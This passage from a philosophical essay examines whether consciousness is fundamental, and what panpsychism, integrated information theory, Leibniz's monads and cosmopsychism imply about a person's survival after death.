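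These laws tie experience closely to what the brain does. One of Chalmers's principles is that the structure of experience matches the structure of the information that a brain makes available for controlling behaviour. He says that wherever we find consciousness in familiar cases, we also find this availability. Another principle is that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience, whether they are made of neurons or silicon chips. To support it, he imagines a person with a small silicon circuit installed next to a matching piece of her brain, and a switch between them. If silicon made a difference to experience, flipping the switch would turn her red experiences blue and back again. Yet she would never notice, because everything that affects what she thinks and says would stay the same. Chalmers finds it very implausible that an attentive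 person's experience could change so much without her noticing.

Chalmers thinks that zombies are logically possible but that the laws of nature rule them out. Under those laws, a working human brain is always conscious, and brains organised in the same way have the same kind of experience. When a brain stops working and decays, it loses the organisation that the laws connect with human experience, and the most natural reading of his theory is that the experience ends too. Being fundamental does not make experience permanent, just as it does not make an electron permanent. Chalmers is open to the idea that very simple information processing comes with very simple experience. If it does, the processes in a corpse might come with some faint experience, though it would have nothing of the dead person's memory or character.

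His theory does leave room for something like an afterlife in silicon. If engineers rebuilt the functional organisation of a dead woman's brain in chips, the result would have experiences just like hers. But the principle covers only which kinds of experience a system has, not whose they are, and the engineers could build two systems that both had experiences just like hers.

A dualist who believes in survival could accept the zombie argument and propose different psychophysical laws, on which experience depends on the brain during life but not after death. The argument doesn't rule this out. Love asks how anyone could test psychophysical laws when scientists can only observe from the outside. This is especially hard to answer for laws about experience after death, because researchers learn which brain processes go with experience mainly from what people report, and a dead brain produces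 no reports, whether or not experience continues.

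## Why some conclude that consciousness is fundamental

If the zombie argument succeeds, the facts physicists describe do not fix the facts about experience. Concluding that experience is fundamental takes a further step, which depends on the difference between what a thing consists in and what causes it. Something is fundamental, in the sense that matters here, if it does not consist in anything else. The entry on panpsychism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a party at Bill's house. The party consists in Bill and his friends dancing and drinking, and nothing more has to happen for there to be a party. If wizards danced and this made a spirit appear, the dance would have caused the spirit, but the spirit would be something extra. The spirit could therefore be fundamental and still have a cause.

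If experience does not consist in anything physicists describe, it may not consist in anything else either, in which case it is fundamental. Or it may consist in something physicists leave out, and that thing may be fundamental instead. Dualists and panpsychists both hold that experience is fundamental. Panpsychists have two main arguments for attributing experience to matter in general.

### The argument from emergence

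Nagel published an influential version in 1979. As the encyclopedia sets it out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Living organisms are wholly material, and any matter could become part of one.
2. Organisms really do have mental states.
3. All the properties of an organism follow intelligibly from the properties of its parts.
4. Its mental states do not follow intelligibly from its physical properties alone.
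5. So ordinary matter has non-physical properties, and mental states follow from these when the matter is arranged in the right way.

The carbon in a brain may have come from a slice of bread, so the properties that make experience possible cannot be limited to a special kind of matter. Nagel called this conclusion panpsychism, although it leaves open whether those properties are themselves conscious.

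*Realistic Monism* (Strawson, 2006) argues that at least some of the basic constituents of matter must involve experience. Strawson calls himself a physicalist, but in the unusual sense that everything concrete is physical, including experiences that physics can never fully describe. He asks how experience could come from particles that have none. A common reply is that water is liquid although no single water molecule is, because liquidity consists of many molecules sliding past one another. Strawson thinks this is as easy to understand as how eleven players, none of them a cricket team, can form one, because the explanation uses the same few ideas throughout, such as shape, mass and motion. An explanation of experience would have to start with those ideas and end with something very different. He compares this to getting objects that take up space from points that take up none, which he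 considers absurd.

Strawson knows that many physicists treat fundamental particles as points, but he replies that nothing real could literally exist at a point because there would be no room for it. He admits to relying on intuition when he considers the similar idea that space might come from something non-spatial. His general principle is that "emergence can't be brute", so if experience arises from matter, something about the matter must make it arise. He concludes that at least some of the ultimate constituents of matter involve experience, and bets that all of them do, since he doubts that nature is so deeply divided at its most basic level. According to Stubenberg, the paper appeared with seventeen commentaries in *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*.

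### Could experience arise by a brute law?

Dualists deny that organisms are wholly material, illusionists deny that there is any experience to explain, and many physicalists think that the gap between brain and experience exists only in our concepts. Someone who rejects all three positions can still resist the argument by saying that matter organised like a brain has experiences because of a law of nature, and that nothing explains the law.

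Strawson says that such emergence would be a miracle every time it happened, and that if we allow it we can rule nothing out, not even concrete things emerging from abstract ones. This seems too strong. A strict law rules out a great deal, even if nothing further explains the law. Strawson allows that the ultimate constituents might have their basic properties for no reason, so he cannot object to brute facts as such. He also says that brains would have to keep producing new physical stuff, which would break the conservation of mass and energy, but a new experience might be a new property of old stuff. The philosopher David Papineau has a better objection. If a new basic property appeared in brains, we would expect it to affect what the matter there does, and there is no sign of this in neuroscience or cell biology.

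If there is such a law, human consciousness is still fundamental, because it does not consist in anything else. But it would presumably end when the brain lost the organisation that produces it, as in Chalmers's naturalistic dualism.

Panpsychists may need brute laws too, because they have to explain how the tiny experiences of particles make up one human mind, which is called the combination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Panpsychism* asks why, if they appeal to a brute law here, the law couldn't connect non-conscious matter to human experience directly. Goff concedes much of this in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, where he says there are arguments that one form of panpsychism has problems like those of physicalism and the other has problems like those of dualism. Some panpsychists reply that emergence from simple experience is at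 least partly intelligible, which would be better than not at all.

### The argument from intrinsic nature

Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington independently reached versions of the other argument in 1927, and Goff defends it today. It does not start from any difficulty in explaining human experience.

1. Physicists describe only the structure of matter and how it behaves.
2. Whatever has this structure and behaviour must also have a nature of its own.
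3. The only such nature we know is experience, which we know from our own case.
4. The simplest hypothesis is that matter elsewhere has a nature of the same kind.
5. So we have reason to think that matter in general involves experience.

Eddington said that everything physicists know about an atom amounts to a schedule of pointer readings on dials. The readings do not show what lies behind them. But each of us knows what lies behind the readings a scientist takes from our own brain, because it is our own consciousness. Eddington thought it "rather silly" to suppose that what lies behind the readings is something incompatible with thought, and then to wonder where thought comes from. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch put the same idea to Horgan, in *Beyond Physicalism*, as "every outside needs an inside".

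Some philosophers deny that physical things must have an intrinsic nature beyond their structure and what they do. James Ladyman and Don Ross argue that reality is structure at every level. Others hold that an electron is nothing more than its dispositions, such as its tendency to repel other electrons. Critics say that defining things only by their dispositions leads to a regress. We understand flammability, the disposition to burn, because we know what burning is. If burning were itself only a disposition to produce something else, and that were only a disposition too, we would never learn what any of them was. In Russell's phrase, "all the things in the world will merely be each other's washing". A defender can answer that each disposition is defined by its place in the whole network, as a station on an underground map can be identified by its connections alone. Critics will reply that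 a station is more than its connections, because it is also a real place. In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism* (2013), Chalmers thinks it is not obvious that intrinsic natures exist, but that the idea is coherent and there is little clear evidence against it.

Even if matter has an inner nature, it need not be experience. Schopenhauer thought it was will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* suggests it could be solidity in Locke's sense, whatever makes bodies keep one another out. Solidity would not help to explain experience, since Mary could presumably learn all about it in her black-and-white room, but this argument only requires that matter have some nature. A dualist will also question the claim that we know the nature of our own brains, because on that view experience belongs to the mind and we learn nothing from it about the inside of matter.

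The move from brains to everything else is the weakest part. Brains are a tiny and very unusual sample of matter, so we should not be confident that all other matter has the same inner nature. Eddington himself did not suppose that what lies behind instrument readings always has the more specialised features of consciousness. Goff defends the move by appealing to simplicity. Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's earlier theory make the same predictions, and physicists chose Einstein's because it was simpler. But it is harder to say which theory of consciousness is simpler, because panpsychism needs only one kind of inner nature but an enormous number of conscious things.

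### The appeal of Russellian monism

Russellian monists think that the inner nature of matter underlies consciousness. Many like this view because it seems to solve a problem that causation poses for dualism.

When you burn your hand and pull it away, the pain seems to make your hand move. But scientists can trace the movement back through muscles and nerves, and most philosophers accept the causal closure of the physical, the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. A dualist can deny closure, say that the pain does nothing, or say that the movement always has two sufficient causes, but all three options are hard to believe.

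A Russellian monist can accept the causal closure of physics and still say that pain moves the hand. Chalmers suggests that whatever plays the role of mass, such as resisting acceleration, might be a very simple kind of experience. Experience would then be part of physical causation. A pain would move a hand much as one billiard ball moves another, through the activity of the small things that make it up. Chalmers calls this a Hegelian argument, with materialism as the thesis, dualism as the antithesis and panpsychism as the synthesis. He does not claim to be confident that panpsychism is true or that it is false.

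This advantage holds only if human experience is made up of smaller experiences. If the smaller ones instead produce something new, the panpsychist faces the dualist's problem again. Robert Howell objects that even the first version fails. If some other inner nature had played the role of negative charge, every particle would have moved the same way, so the nature that actually plays it seems to be "just along for the causal ride". Defenders reply that a cause does not have to guarantee its effect in every possible world. Striking a match causes a flame, even though it might not have under different laws of nature. This is a fair reply about causation, but it leaves the oddity that zombies raised. People whose particles had different inner natures could have had no experiences and still have talked about experience in the same words we use.

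### Natures that are not yet conscious

Panprotopsychism is a rival version of Russellian monism on which matter need not be conscious. It holds that the basic constituents of matter have special properties that are not experiences but together constitute experience when arranged in the right way. Any physicalist could say something similar about ordinary physical properties, so Chalmers adds two conditions. The special properties must not be structural, and someone who knew all about them and their arrangement must be able to work out by reasoning alone what the resulting experiences are like.

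Strawson thinks that this only renames the problem. He argues that if the special properties involve no experience, experience is as hard to explain as before, and if they do involve it, the view is panpsychism. Chalmers has a good reply, which is that the arguments against physicalism show at most that experience does not follow from structure. They leave open whether it could follow from something that is neither structure nor experience.

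It is hard to say what such a property would be. The philosopher Sam Coleman defends the view that matter contains qualities like the redness of a red experience, which usually exist without anyone experiencing them. In his view, an organism experiences one of these qualities when it plays the right part in the organism's thinking. Many people find a pain quality that nobody feels as hard to imagine as a conscious electron. Other panprotopsychists say that we do not know what the properties are and perhaps never will.

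If panprotopsychism is true, consciousness is not fundamental, and particles that leave a dead body take no experience with them. Russellian monism therefore leaves open whether consciousness is fundamental, which is why Amy Kind complains that it takes us back to where we started. Strawson's argument would settle the question if brute emergence and panprotopsychism were both impossible, but he has not shown that either is.

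### The complaint that panpsychism predicts nothing

The blog post *A BBC show on panpsychism once again shows that there’s no “there” there* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020) quotes a critic who accuses panpsychists of taking a property such as spin and renaming it "consciousness". A defender replies that physicists predict how things with spin behave but don't tell us what spin is in itself, which is what panpsychists are making a claim about.

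Panpsychism is more than a change of name, as its defenders say, since it implies that there is something it is like to be an electron. But critics are right that nobody could find this out by measuring electrons. Experiments on brains don't help either, since they show at most which processes go with which experiences. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, argues that researchers can study these links while setting aside most of the disagreement about what consciousness is. Panpsychists have to rely on judgements about what is simple or intelligible, which can support only modest confidence.

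### What "fundamental" does not mean

Even if matter is conscious at every level, several things people associate with the word "fundamental" do not follow, including that consciousness lasts forever. Some panpsychists believe in fundamental minds that come to an end. Mørch and William Seager defend the view that small subjects fuse to form a human mind and stop existing in the process.

Consciousness could be fundamental and still be unable to exist apart from matter. For a panpsychist of Russell's kind, experience is what matter is like from the inside, so a mind without matter makes no sense. A fundamental consciousness also need not be a particular person. Mørch attributes only extremely simple qualities to most of nature, with nothing like human thought or self-awareness, and she regards a table as a mere collection of conscious particles.

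"Conserved" is a different idea. Physicists call a quantity conserved if its total in an isolated system never changes. Electric charge is conserved. The electron and positron that disappear when they meet have charges of minus one and plus one, so the total charge is zero before and after.

When someone takes a torch apart, the total charge stays the same, but the circuit no longer exists, because a circuit is a closed path that charge can flow around and the separated parts don't form one. The conservation of charge doesn't imply that the circuit has gone somewhere. If someone rebuilds the circuit from the same parts, the conservation of charge also doesn't determine whether it is the old circuit or a new one.

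### Consciousness and the conservation of energy

A popular argument for life after death borrows its main premise from physics:

1. Energy cannot be created or destroyed.
2. Consciousness is energy.
3. So consciousness cannot be destroyed.

Energy takes many forms, and the law of conservation applies only to the total, so any one form can run out. When a torch battery goes flat, its chemical energy has turned into light and heat, and none has been lost. So if consciousness is a form of energy, it could turn into a form that is not conscious. After a death, the body's energy passes into the surroundings as heat, or into whatever feeds on the body, leaving no missing energy for physicists to explain.

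Someone could avoid this by saying that every form of energy is conscious. Strawson comes close when he writes that all physical stuff is energy and that all energy involves experience. If he is right, there is experience of some kind wherever the energy goes. But conservation of energy would still guarantee only that the total amount of energy stays the same, not that any particular experience continues or that later experiences belong to the person who died. Strawson himself firmly rejects the idea that stones and tables are subjects of experience.

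General anaesthesia suggests that this kind of permanence has little value to a person. A patient under deep anaesthesia usually feels nothing, although her brain still has nearly all its matter and plenty of energy. A panpsychist can say that the particles in her brain keep having tiny experiences throughout the operation. That may be true, but she doesn't feel them, and they are the only experiences that conservation of energy could guarantee after her death.

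## Panpsychism: minds built from smaller minds

A person has one mind when she is awake, and panpsychists think her brain also contains an enormous number of smaller minds. How her mind is related to these smaller ones determines what can happen to it when her brain decays.

Constitutive panpsychists think that a person's mind is just small minds related in the right way. In *Cosmopsychism, Micropsychism and the Grounding Relation*, Goff defines the view as the claim that the ordinary consciousness of humans and animals is not fundamental, because it is grounded in a more basic consciousness found throughout nature. So constitutive panpsychists cannot argue that their own consciousness will last because it is fundamental. Emergent panpsychists think that the small minds produce a new mind, which either exists alongside them or replaces them.

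### The combination problem

In 1890 William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. James thought that feelings were like this too, and that packing them together would never produce a further feeling that included them all. Chalmers divides the difficulty into three problems:

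1. Subjects: how could many small subjects make up one larger subject?
2. Qualities: physicists recognise only a few kinds of fundamental particle, so there are presumably only a few basic qualities of experience. How could these yield the taste of mint, the smell of petrol and everything else that people feel?
3. Structure: a visual field seems smooth and contains whole objects, while a brain consists of billions of separate cells in a quite different arrangement. If experience is what the brain is like from the inside, why do the two have such different structures?

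The problem of subjects matters most to the question of surviving death. Goff once made this problem harder by adapting the zombie argument. It seems conceivable that every particle in my brain has its own tiny experience but that nobody has my experience as a whole. Anyone who thinks zombies refute physicalism seems bound to say that this case refutes constitutive panpsychism.

### A subject that sees only red and a subject that sees only blue

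Sam Coleman, who believes there are qualities that nobody experiences, argues that subjects cannot combine. Suppose that one subject, Red, sees only red, and another, Blue, sees only blue. Suppose also that they make up a larger subject in which both points of view survive.

1. If Red's point of view survives in the larger subject, the larger subject sees only red.
2. If Blue's point of view survives in it, the larger subject sees only blue.
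3. Nothing can see only red and also see only blue.
4. So the two points of view cannot both survive in the larger subject.

The larger subject might see red and blue side by side, which neither Red nor Blue ever did. Coleman would say that such a subject has replaced them and is not made of them.

A constitutive panpsychist can object to the word "only". Red does not see blue, but this absence need not be part of what Red's experience is like, just as most people never notice that they cannot see ultraviolet. The larger subject could then share both Red's experience of red and Blue's experience of blue. Coleman can answer that a point of view is more than a list of experiences, and is partly defined by what it leaves out. I think the objection succeeds against the argument as stated, but it requires that the same experience can belong to two subjects. It also doesn't explain why the larger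 subject should exist.

### Composite subjects

In *4. Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, on The Brains Blog, Luke Roelofs proposes that whenever a part of something has an experience, the whole has that same experience. Similarly, anything whose parts have mass has mass itself. Roelofs accepts the implication that a table is conscious, as are the air in a room, the solar system, and the pair consisting of Roelofs and a friend called John.

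Many panpsychists would like to avoid this result, but Roelofs argues that they can't. One could rearrange a brain into a table leg step by step, and no step looks like the point at which a fundamental property should vanish. Roelofs adds that these overlapping subjects don't increase the amount of consciousness in the world, because they are different ways of dividing up the same experiences. Most people care about a richer kind of consciousness, which includes attention, memory and planning. On Roelofs's view, a whole has this kind only to the extent that an experience in one part can affect what happens in the others.

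For the problem of qualities, Roelofs suggests that experiences can blend. Seeing orange may be experiencing red and yellow together without being able to tell them apart. A reader objected that two smells in the air might cause one experience that doesn't have two parts. Roelofs granted the distinction but thought that some experiences do have such parts. Whether an experience has parts is hard to check, since a perfect blend would seem simple to the person having it.

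Goff has proposed that when smaller subjects stand in a special relation, "phenomenal bonding", they must form a larger subject. On his view, when we imagine all the particles in a brain without the person, we leave out this relation. We have no clear idea of it, because physicists describe relations only from the outside and introspection shows each of us just one mind. Goff suggests that it might be the inner nature of the spatial relation, but then any group of things in space would bond, and the table would again be conscious. The proposal shows that combination might be possible, but so far "phenomenal bonding" is mostly a name for whatever would solve the problem. A physicalist could equally suppose that some unknown feature of neurons guarantees experience.

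If a human being is a composite subject of this kind, death reverses the combination. As neurons stop signalling to one another, experiences in one part of the brain no longer affect the rest, and the rich consciousness fades, possibly with no exact moment at which it ends. The small minds remain, with the same simple kind of experience as before. Kuske and Roelofs (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, conclude that panpsychism has little room for personal immortality, because there is no individual soul to survive the brain. They think what remains is better described as akin to the dead person and descended from her than as her continuation. They compare the comfort in this to that of leaving behind children or ideas.

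### Schermbrucker's persisting selves

Schermbrucker draws a more hopeful conclusion in *Selfhood Beyond Death* (2024). Kuske and Roelofs cite it as an argument, based on constitutive panpsychism, that personal selves persist through consciousness after death.

If every collection of particles is conscious, the particles that make up a woman when she dies will together still make up a single conscious subject after they scatter, not just many separate small minds. Roelofs allows a possible exception for collections whose parts do not interact at all, but gravity reaches so far that this excludes almost nothing in practice.

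For this to give her personal survival, Schermbrucker needs her to be that subject, and there are three ways she might be. She might be the collection of particles. But a living body replaces most of its matter over the years, so the collection she had at twenty is not the one she dies with at eighty. The later collection also existed before her birth, spread over fields and oceans, and hardly anyone would say that she did. Or she might be the organisation that successive collections take on. This would explain how she lived to eighty, but decay destroys that organisation. Or her self might be something so basic that it is already present in the small minds. Then it would survive, but the same small minds may later help make up other people, and nothing would make the self in them hers rather than theirs.

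Constitutive panpsychism gives a reason to expect some consciousness after death, and perhaps even a unified subject, but the claim that either is the person who died needs a separate defence. The person's memories and character would be gone in any case, because they depended on connections between the person's parts.

### Fused subjects

The fusion view that Seager and Mørch defend avoids Coleman's argument because the small subjects stop existing, so Red's and Blue's points of view do not have to survive. Seager compares fusion to the formation of a black hole. In classical physics, a settled black hole has mass, electric charge and spin, but no record of the things that went into it.

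Fusion has trouble explaining why electrons in brains seem to behave like electrons everywhere else. If an electron's simple experience underlies its behaviour, as Russellian panpsychists think, and that experience disappears in a brain, something else must make the electron behave as it did before. Seager and Mørch could say that the fused mind now does this for every particle it has absorbed. But it is odd that one large mind would produce exactly the same behaviour as many separate particles, and if it did not, physicists should be able to detect the difference in brains.

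Death is more abrupt if the person's mind was formed by fusion. When the conditions for fusion fail, the person's subject ends and small subjects appear. These were not parts of her, since she contained no small subjects while she lived, and it is unclear whether they are the same ones that originally fused.

If fusion also fails in dreamless sleep, her subject ends every night. A defender might say that the same subject comes back in the morning. If it can return after eight hours, a longer gap may not in itself prevent its return. But in the morning the subject has the same brain, with the same memories, to return to, whereas after death the brain's particles disperse.

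### Entangled subjects

The physicists Gambini and Pullin (2025), in *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism*, argue that the combination problem depends on the assumption from classical physics that the properties of the parts determine the properties of the whole. Quantum particles can be entangled, meaning they have a joint state that does not divide into a separate state for each. For example, two particles in the singlet state have a total spin of zero, although neither has a definite spin of its own in any direction. Describing a joint state of *n* such particles can take 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers, which for three hundred particles is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Gambini and Pullin think that this large range of possible states could account for the variety of human experience.

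They are panprotopsychists, so they call a simple quantum system a "proto-subject" rather than a conscious subject. When two proto-subjects become entangled, they lose their individuality and a single new one replaces them. A human subject would be a large entangled system that affects when neurons fire. They use physicist Matthew Fisher's hypothesis as a possible example, in which calcium phosphate clusters called Posner molecules preserve entanglement in the brain.

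Nobody has shown that brains contain entangled states like this, and warm, wet surroundings usually disrupt such states very quickly. Gambini (2025), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, makes the view's plausibility depend on future evidence of robust entanglement linked to the firing of neurons. Even with that evidence, the singlet state would show only that a whole can have a physical property that its parts do not fix, not why the whole should be a subject. Entanglement is also very common, as Gambini and Pullin point out. A system normally loses its quantum behaviour by becoming entangled with its surroundings, so if entangled subjects always merge, it is hard to see why a person's mind does not merge with the air. To avoid this, Gambini and Pullin need some event to break the entanglement first. They think measurements produce such events, but physicists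 disagree about what a measurement is.

Their subjects do not last long even in life. A proto-subject begins with the event that puts a system into a certain state and ends with the event the system then produces, though some of its properties may carry over. To account for a human life, they need a succession of such subjects, held together by the information stored in the brain, present experience and the person's own choices. They quote the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's view that the soul is just the succession of one's experiences from birth to the present.

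On this account, the succession would end at death, because the brain would no longer store the information or provide the entangled system. The particles would go on as proto-subjects in other states, but there might be no fact about which of them had been hers. Gambini and Pullin note that two electrons differ only in their states, so nobody can say which electron is in which state. This is also a problem for anyone who hopes to survive as a particular collection of particles.

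### Integrated information theory and Christof Koch

Mørch takes her rule for when minds fuse from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. The theory measures how far a system works as a whole by its amount of integrated information, written Φ. Roughly, Φ is how much the system's power to affect its own states would fall if the system were divided into parts in the way that makes the least difference. The light detectors in a digital camera do not affect one another, so dividing the sensor changes nothing and its Φ is zero, whereas regions of the human cortex affect one another constantly.

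Many systems overlap, such as a neuron, the brain that contains it, and a pair of people in conversation. According to integrated information theory, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. Two people talking exchange far less information than flows within each of their brains, so each person is conscious but the pair is not. *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* (Roelofs and Kuske, 2024) gives the example of a water molecule that is conscious in the air and loses its consciousness when a brain absorbs it. A plant is probably a society of conscious cells, because each cell is more integrated than the whole plant. The original theory is not strictly panpsychist, since it denies consciousness to the parts of a conscious whole. Mørch's version adds that all matter is conscious in itself and uses Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, to determine when that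 consciousness combines.

The same rule determines when a person's consciousness ends. In 2005 Marcello Massimini, Tononi and colleagues sent magnetic pulses into the brains of volunteers and recorded the electrical response. The activity spread to distant parts of the cortex when the volunteers were awake, but died out near where it began when they were in deep sleep. As a brain dies, its regions permanently lose their influence on one another, until the whole brain has less integrated information than some of its parts. The person's consciousness then ends, even if many of her cells are still alive, and smaller systems such as single cells become conscious instead.

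The theory allows a mind to end without injury. If surgeons could join two people's brains with more and more nerve fibres, the joined system would at some point have more integrated information than either brain. Both minds would then disappear, and one new mind would replace them. This seems a strange result of adding one fibre, and it is a drawback of using a sharp rule instead of Roelofs's degrees.

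More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in 2023 calling the theory pseudoscience. Supporters of rival theories planned a large experiment together, and its results, published in 2025, did not show the sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex that the theory predicted. But what the theory implies about death doesn't depend on its exact formula. Any panpsychist who thinks a human subject depends on the brain working as a whole must conclude that the subject ends when the brain stops working that way.

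Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, has long defended integrated information theory. Wojciechowska (2026) reports in *Czy mózg jest tylko filtrem?* ("Is the brain only a filter?") that his ideas featured at "Behind and Beyond the Brain", a symposium in Porto in April 2026. She writes that he asks whether neuroscientists' assumption that thoughts, emotions and subjective experiences arise in networks of neurons is incomplete. *What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?* (Öz, 2026) presents the alternative that consciousness might be the fabric of reality.

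The view that consciousness is fundamental supports survival after death less than it seems to, because human minds could still form only where there are working brains, as Mørch believes. If the brain only filtered consciousness and did not produce it, that consciousness might outlast the brain. But this idea does not fit integrated information theory, which holds that a person's experience is the integrated structure itself, so none of it remains when the structure breaks down.

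### Leibniz's indestructible selves

In all these theories, a person's mind depends on an arrangement of smaller things, which can break up. Leibniz, a panpsychist of a sort, denied that the mind depends on such an arrangement. In the *Monadology* of 1714 he argued that composite things must consist of simple ones, which he called monads. A monad has no parts, so it can't break up, and only God could create or annihilate one. Every monad has perceptions, though most are too faint and confused for it to notice. A human body corresponds to a vast number of monads, but a human self is only one of them, with clearer perceptions than the rest. Leibniz therefore doesn't have to explain how several subjects could combine into one.

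Leibniz had to explain why a simple thing should have experiences that fit the condition of a complicated brain. He answered that monads never affect one another and that God made them to stay in step from the beginning, like clocks that always agree. Someone who does not believe this might look for the simple self inside the brain. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm once suggested that a person might be a microscopic particle there. Such a particle could easily survive cremation, but nobody has found one with this role, and it is hard to see what it would experience once the nerves that supplied it with sights and sounds were gone.

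Kant found a gap in the argument that anything simple, meaning without parts, must last. Such a thing cannot break up, but its powers might still fade gradually until nothing was left, as a sound dies away. Leibniz could answer that nothing in nature would make a monad fade completely, but this is a separate claim about nature that does not follow from the monad's simplicity.

Leibniz thought that the soul survives death, but that no created soul ever exists entirely without a body. In his view, an animal's body shrinks at death to something too small to see, and its perceptions become as confused as ours are in a faint or a dreamless sleep. He argued that we must perceive something even in those states, because we have perceptions as soon as we wake, and a perception can only come from an earlier perception. He also believed that a monad keeps traces of everything that has happened to it.

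But a trace that someone cannot recall does not give her a memory. Nešić's *Self* discusses Jimmy G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. In 1975 Jimmy's amnesia reached back to 1945, and he could hold new memories for only a couple of seconds. Sacks thought that something of Jimmy's self remained, and Leibniz could say that traces of those thirty years remained too. Yet Jimmy could not recover them while most of his brain was still working, and a monad with almost no body left seems even less able to. Leibniz believed that God would preserve the memory and personality of human souls. He relied on God's justice for this because the simplicity of monads gives a human soul no more than it gives a worm's.

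## Cosmopsychism: one conscious universe

Like Leibniz, cosmopsychists do not have to explain how subjects combine. They start with one consciousness that belongs to the whole universe and try to explain how human minds come from it. Most of them borrow from a view about wholes and parts that is not about consciousness.

### Priority monism

Schaffer (2010), in *Monism*, defends priority monism, the view that the universe as a whole is the only basic concrete object and everything else in it depends on the whole. He compares the universe to a circle. Most people would say a circle is more basic than its two semicircles, since a semicircle is just what you get by considering half of the circle. A heap of sand is different, because the grains could exist without the heap. Schaffer does not deny that there are planets, pebbles and people. He thinks philosophers have dismissed monism because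 they confused priority monism with existence monism, the claim that only one thing exists.

His argument from physics uses quantum entanglement:

1. The universe is a single entangled system.
2. An entangled system is a fundamental whole.
3. So the universe is a fundamental whole.

For the second premise, he considers two electrons in the singlet state, which physicists write as (|↑⟩|↓⟩ − |↓⟩|↑⟩)/√2. The first arrow in each pair gives one electron's spin, and the second gives the other's. Squaring 1/√2 gives a probability of one half for finding the first electron up and the second down, and one half for the reverse. The electrons are never found both up or both down. You could not work this out from a separate description of each electron, even if you also knew the distance between them. Schaffer argues that a world's basic objects should fix everything else in it, so the two electrons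 cannot be basic.

To support the first premise, he points out that everything interacted at the Big Bang, and that interactions produce entanglement. The Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum states change over time, then tends to spread the entanglement further. In addition, almost all mathematically possible states of a universe are entangled.

Someone who thinks particles are basic can reply that entanglement is just another basic relation between them, like distance. Schaffer answers that particles may not be basic in quantum field theory, where an accelerating observer can detect many particles in a region that seems empty to an observer who is not accelerating. This is a good answer. The first premise seems more doubtful, because it assumes that quantum states do not collapse in a way that breaks entanglement, and physicists disagree about whether they do. Calosi argues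 that whether quantum mechanics supports monism depends on its interpretation. Even if the universe is a fundamental whole, this does not show that it is conscious.

### Starting with one consciousness

A cosmopsychist adds that the basic whole is conscious, and can adapt the argument from intrinsic nature to support this. If experience is what matter is like in itself, and matter is fundamentally one thing, then there is fundamentally one experience. Cosmopsychists then don't have to explain how billions of small subjects became one person, because their theory starts with a consciousness that is already unified.

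Nagasawa and Wager, in *Panpsychism and Priority Cosmopsychism*, compare a human experience to a perfectly smooth painting. Such a painting could not consist of small dots, but it could be a section of a larger, equally smooth painting. They also point out that panpsychists usually need matter to have a smallest level, where the smallest minds would be found. If matter can be divided into smaller parts forever, there is no such level. A cosmopsychist needs only the largest level, which certainly exists.

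But cosmopsychists face the reverse problem of explaining how one universal consciousness could contain or produce many separate subjects. This is called the decombination problem, and cosmopsychists disagree mainly about how to solve it.

### Four conscious universes

In Goff's version, the universe is a subject, and human minds are aspects of it. Your experience now might include a colour, a sound and a mood. Goff finds it natural to think that the whole experience comes first and that these are aspects of it, not ingredients. He thinks a human mind relates to the cosmic mind in the same way. In *Beyond Cosmopsychism and the Great I Am*, Albahari illustrates this with three people. One feels pain, one sees red and one hears buzzing. On Goff's view, the universe has a single experience that includes the pain from the first person's perspective, the red from the second's and the buzzing from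 the third's.

Goff argues in *Cosmopsychism, Micropsychism and the Grounding Relation* that people are more real if they are aspects of a conscious universe than if constitutive panpsychism is true. He thinks that if a person's mind is nothing more than many small minds, then talk about her mind is only a convenient way of talking about them. But an aspect can be as real as the whole it belongs to.

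Itay Shani also believes in a cosmic subject, but compares it to an ocean in which individual people are whirlpools. A whirlpool is made entirely of water but has its own shape and boundary for a while. In Albahari's summary of his theory, a person gets two general features from the cosmic field: there is something it is like to be her, and she has a perspective. Her particular thoughts and feelings depend on the local pattern and are hidden from the universe. *Beyond Combination*, which Shani wrote with Joachim Keppler, identifies cosmic consciousness with the vacuum state of quantum fields, the lowest-energy state, in which no particles are present. Physicists have good reason to believe that the vacuum state exists, but not that it is conscious.

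The Australian philosopher Freya Mathews thinks of the universe as a living self that strives to maintain itself, with smaller selves inside it that do the same. Kastrup (2018), in *The Universe in Consciousness*, credits her with seeing that consciousness need not be divided up the way matter seems to be. In her version, the universe may be affected by the smaller selves without being able to feel what they feel. She compares this to psychoanalysis, in which unconscious parts of the mind can influence a person's life without her becoming aware of them.

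Nagasawa and Wager claim only that there is a cosmic consciousness and that it is more basic than ours, without assuming that the universe is a subject. This consciousness might belong to God, or it might be something from which experience derives rather than experience itself. To explain how a single consciousness could be so varied, they adapt Schaffer's suggestion about how a single universe could be varied. Just as the universe might be spiky in one place and flat in another, cosmic consciousness might be red in one region and blue in another. This explains the variety, but not why some regions are separate subjects with no access to the rest.

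### Fiona's fear of death

In 1909 William James raised two objections to the idealists of his time, many of whom believed in an all-knowing cosmic mind that contained every human mind. Albahari raises both against today's cosmopsychists.

James's first objection was that people have some experiences only because they are ignorant. They are curious, doubtful, or worried about things that an all-knowing mind would already know. Albahari's example is Fiona, who intensely and constantly fears that death will annihilate her. If her mind is an aspect of a cosmic mind, the cosmic mind must feel this fear too. But an eternal, all-knowing mind could hardly be afraid of dying.

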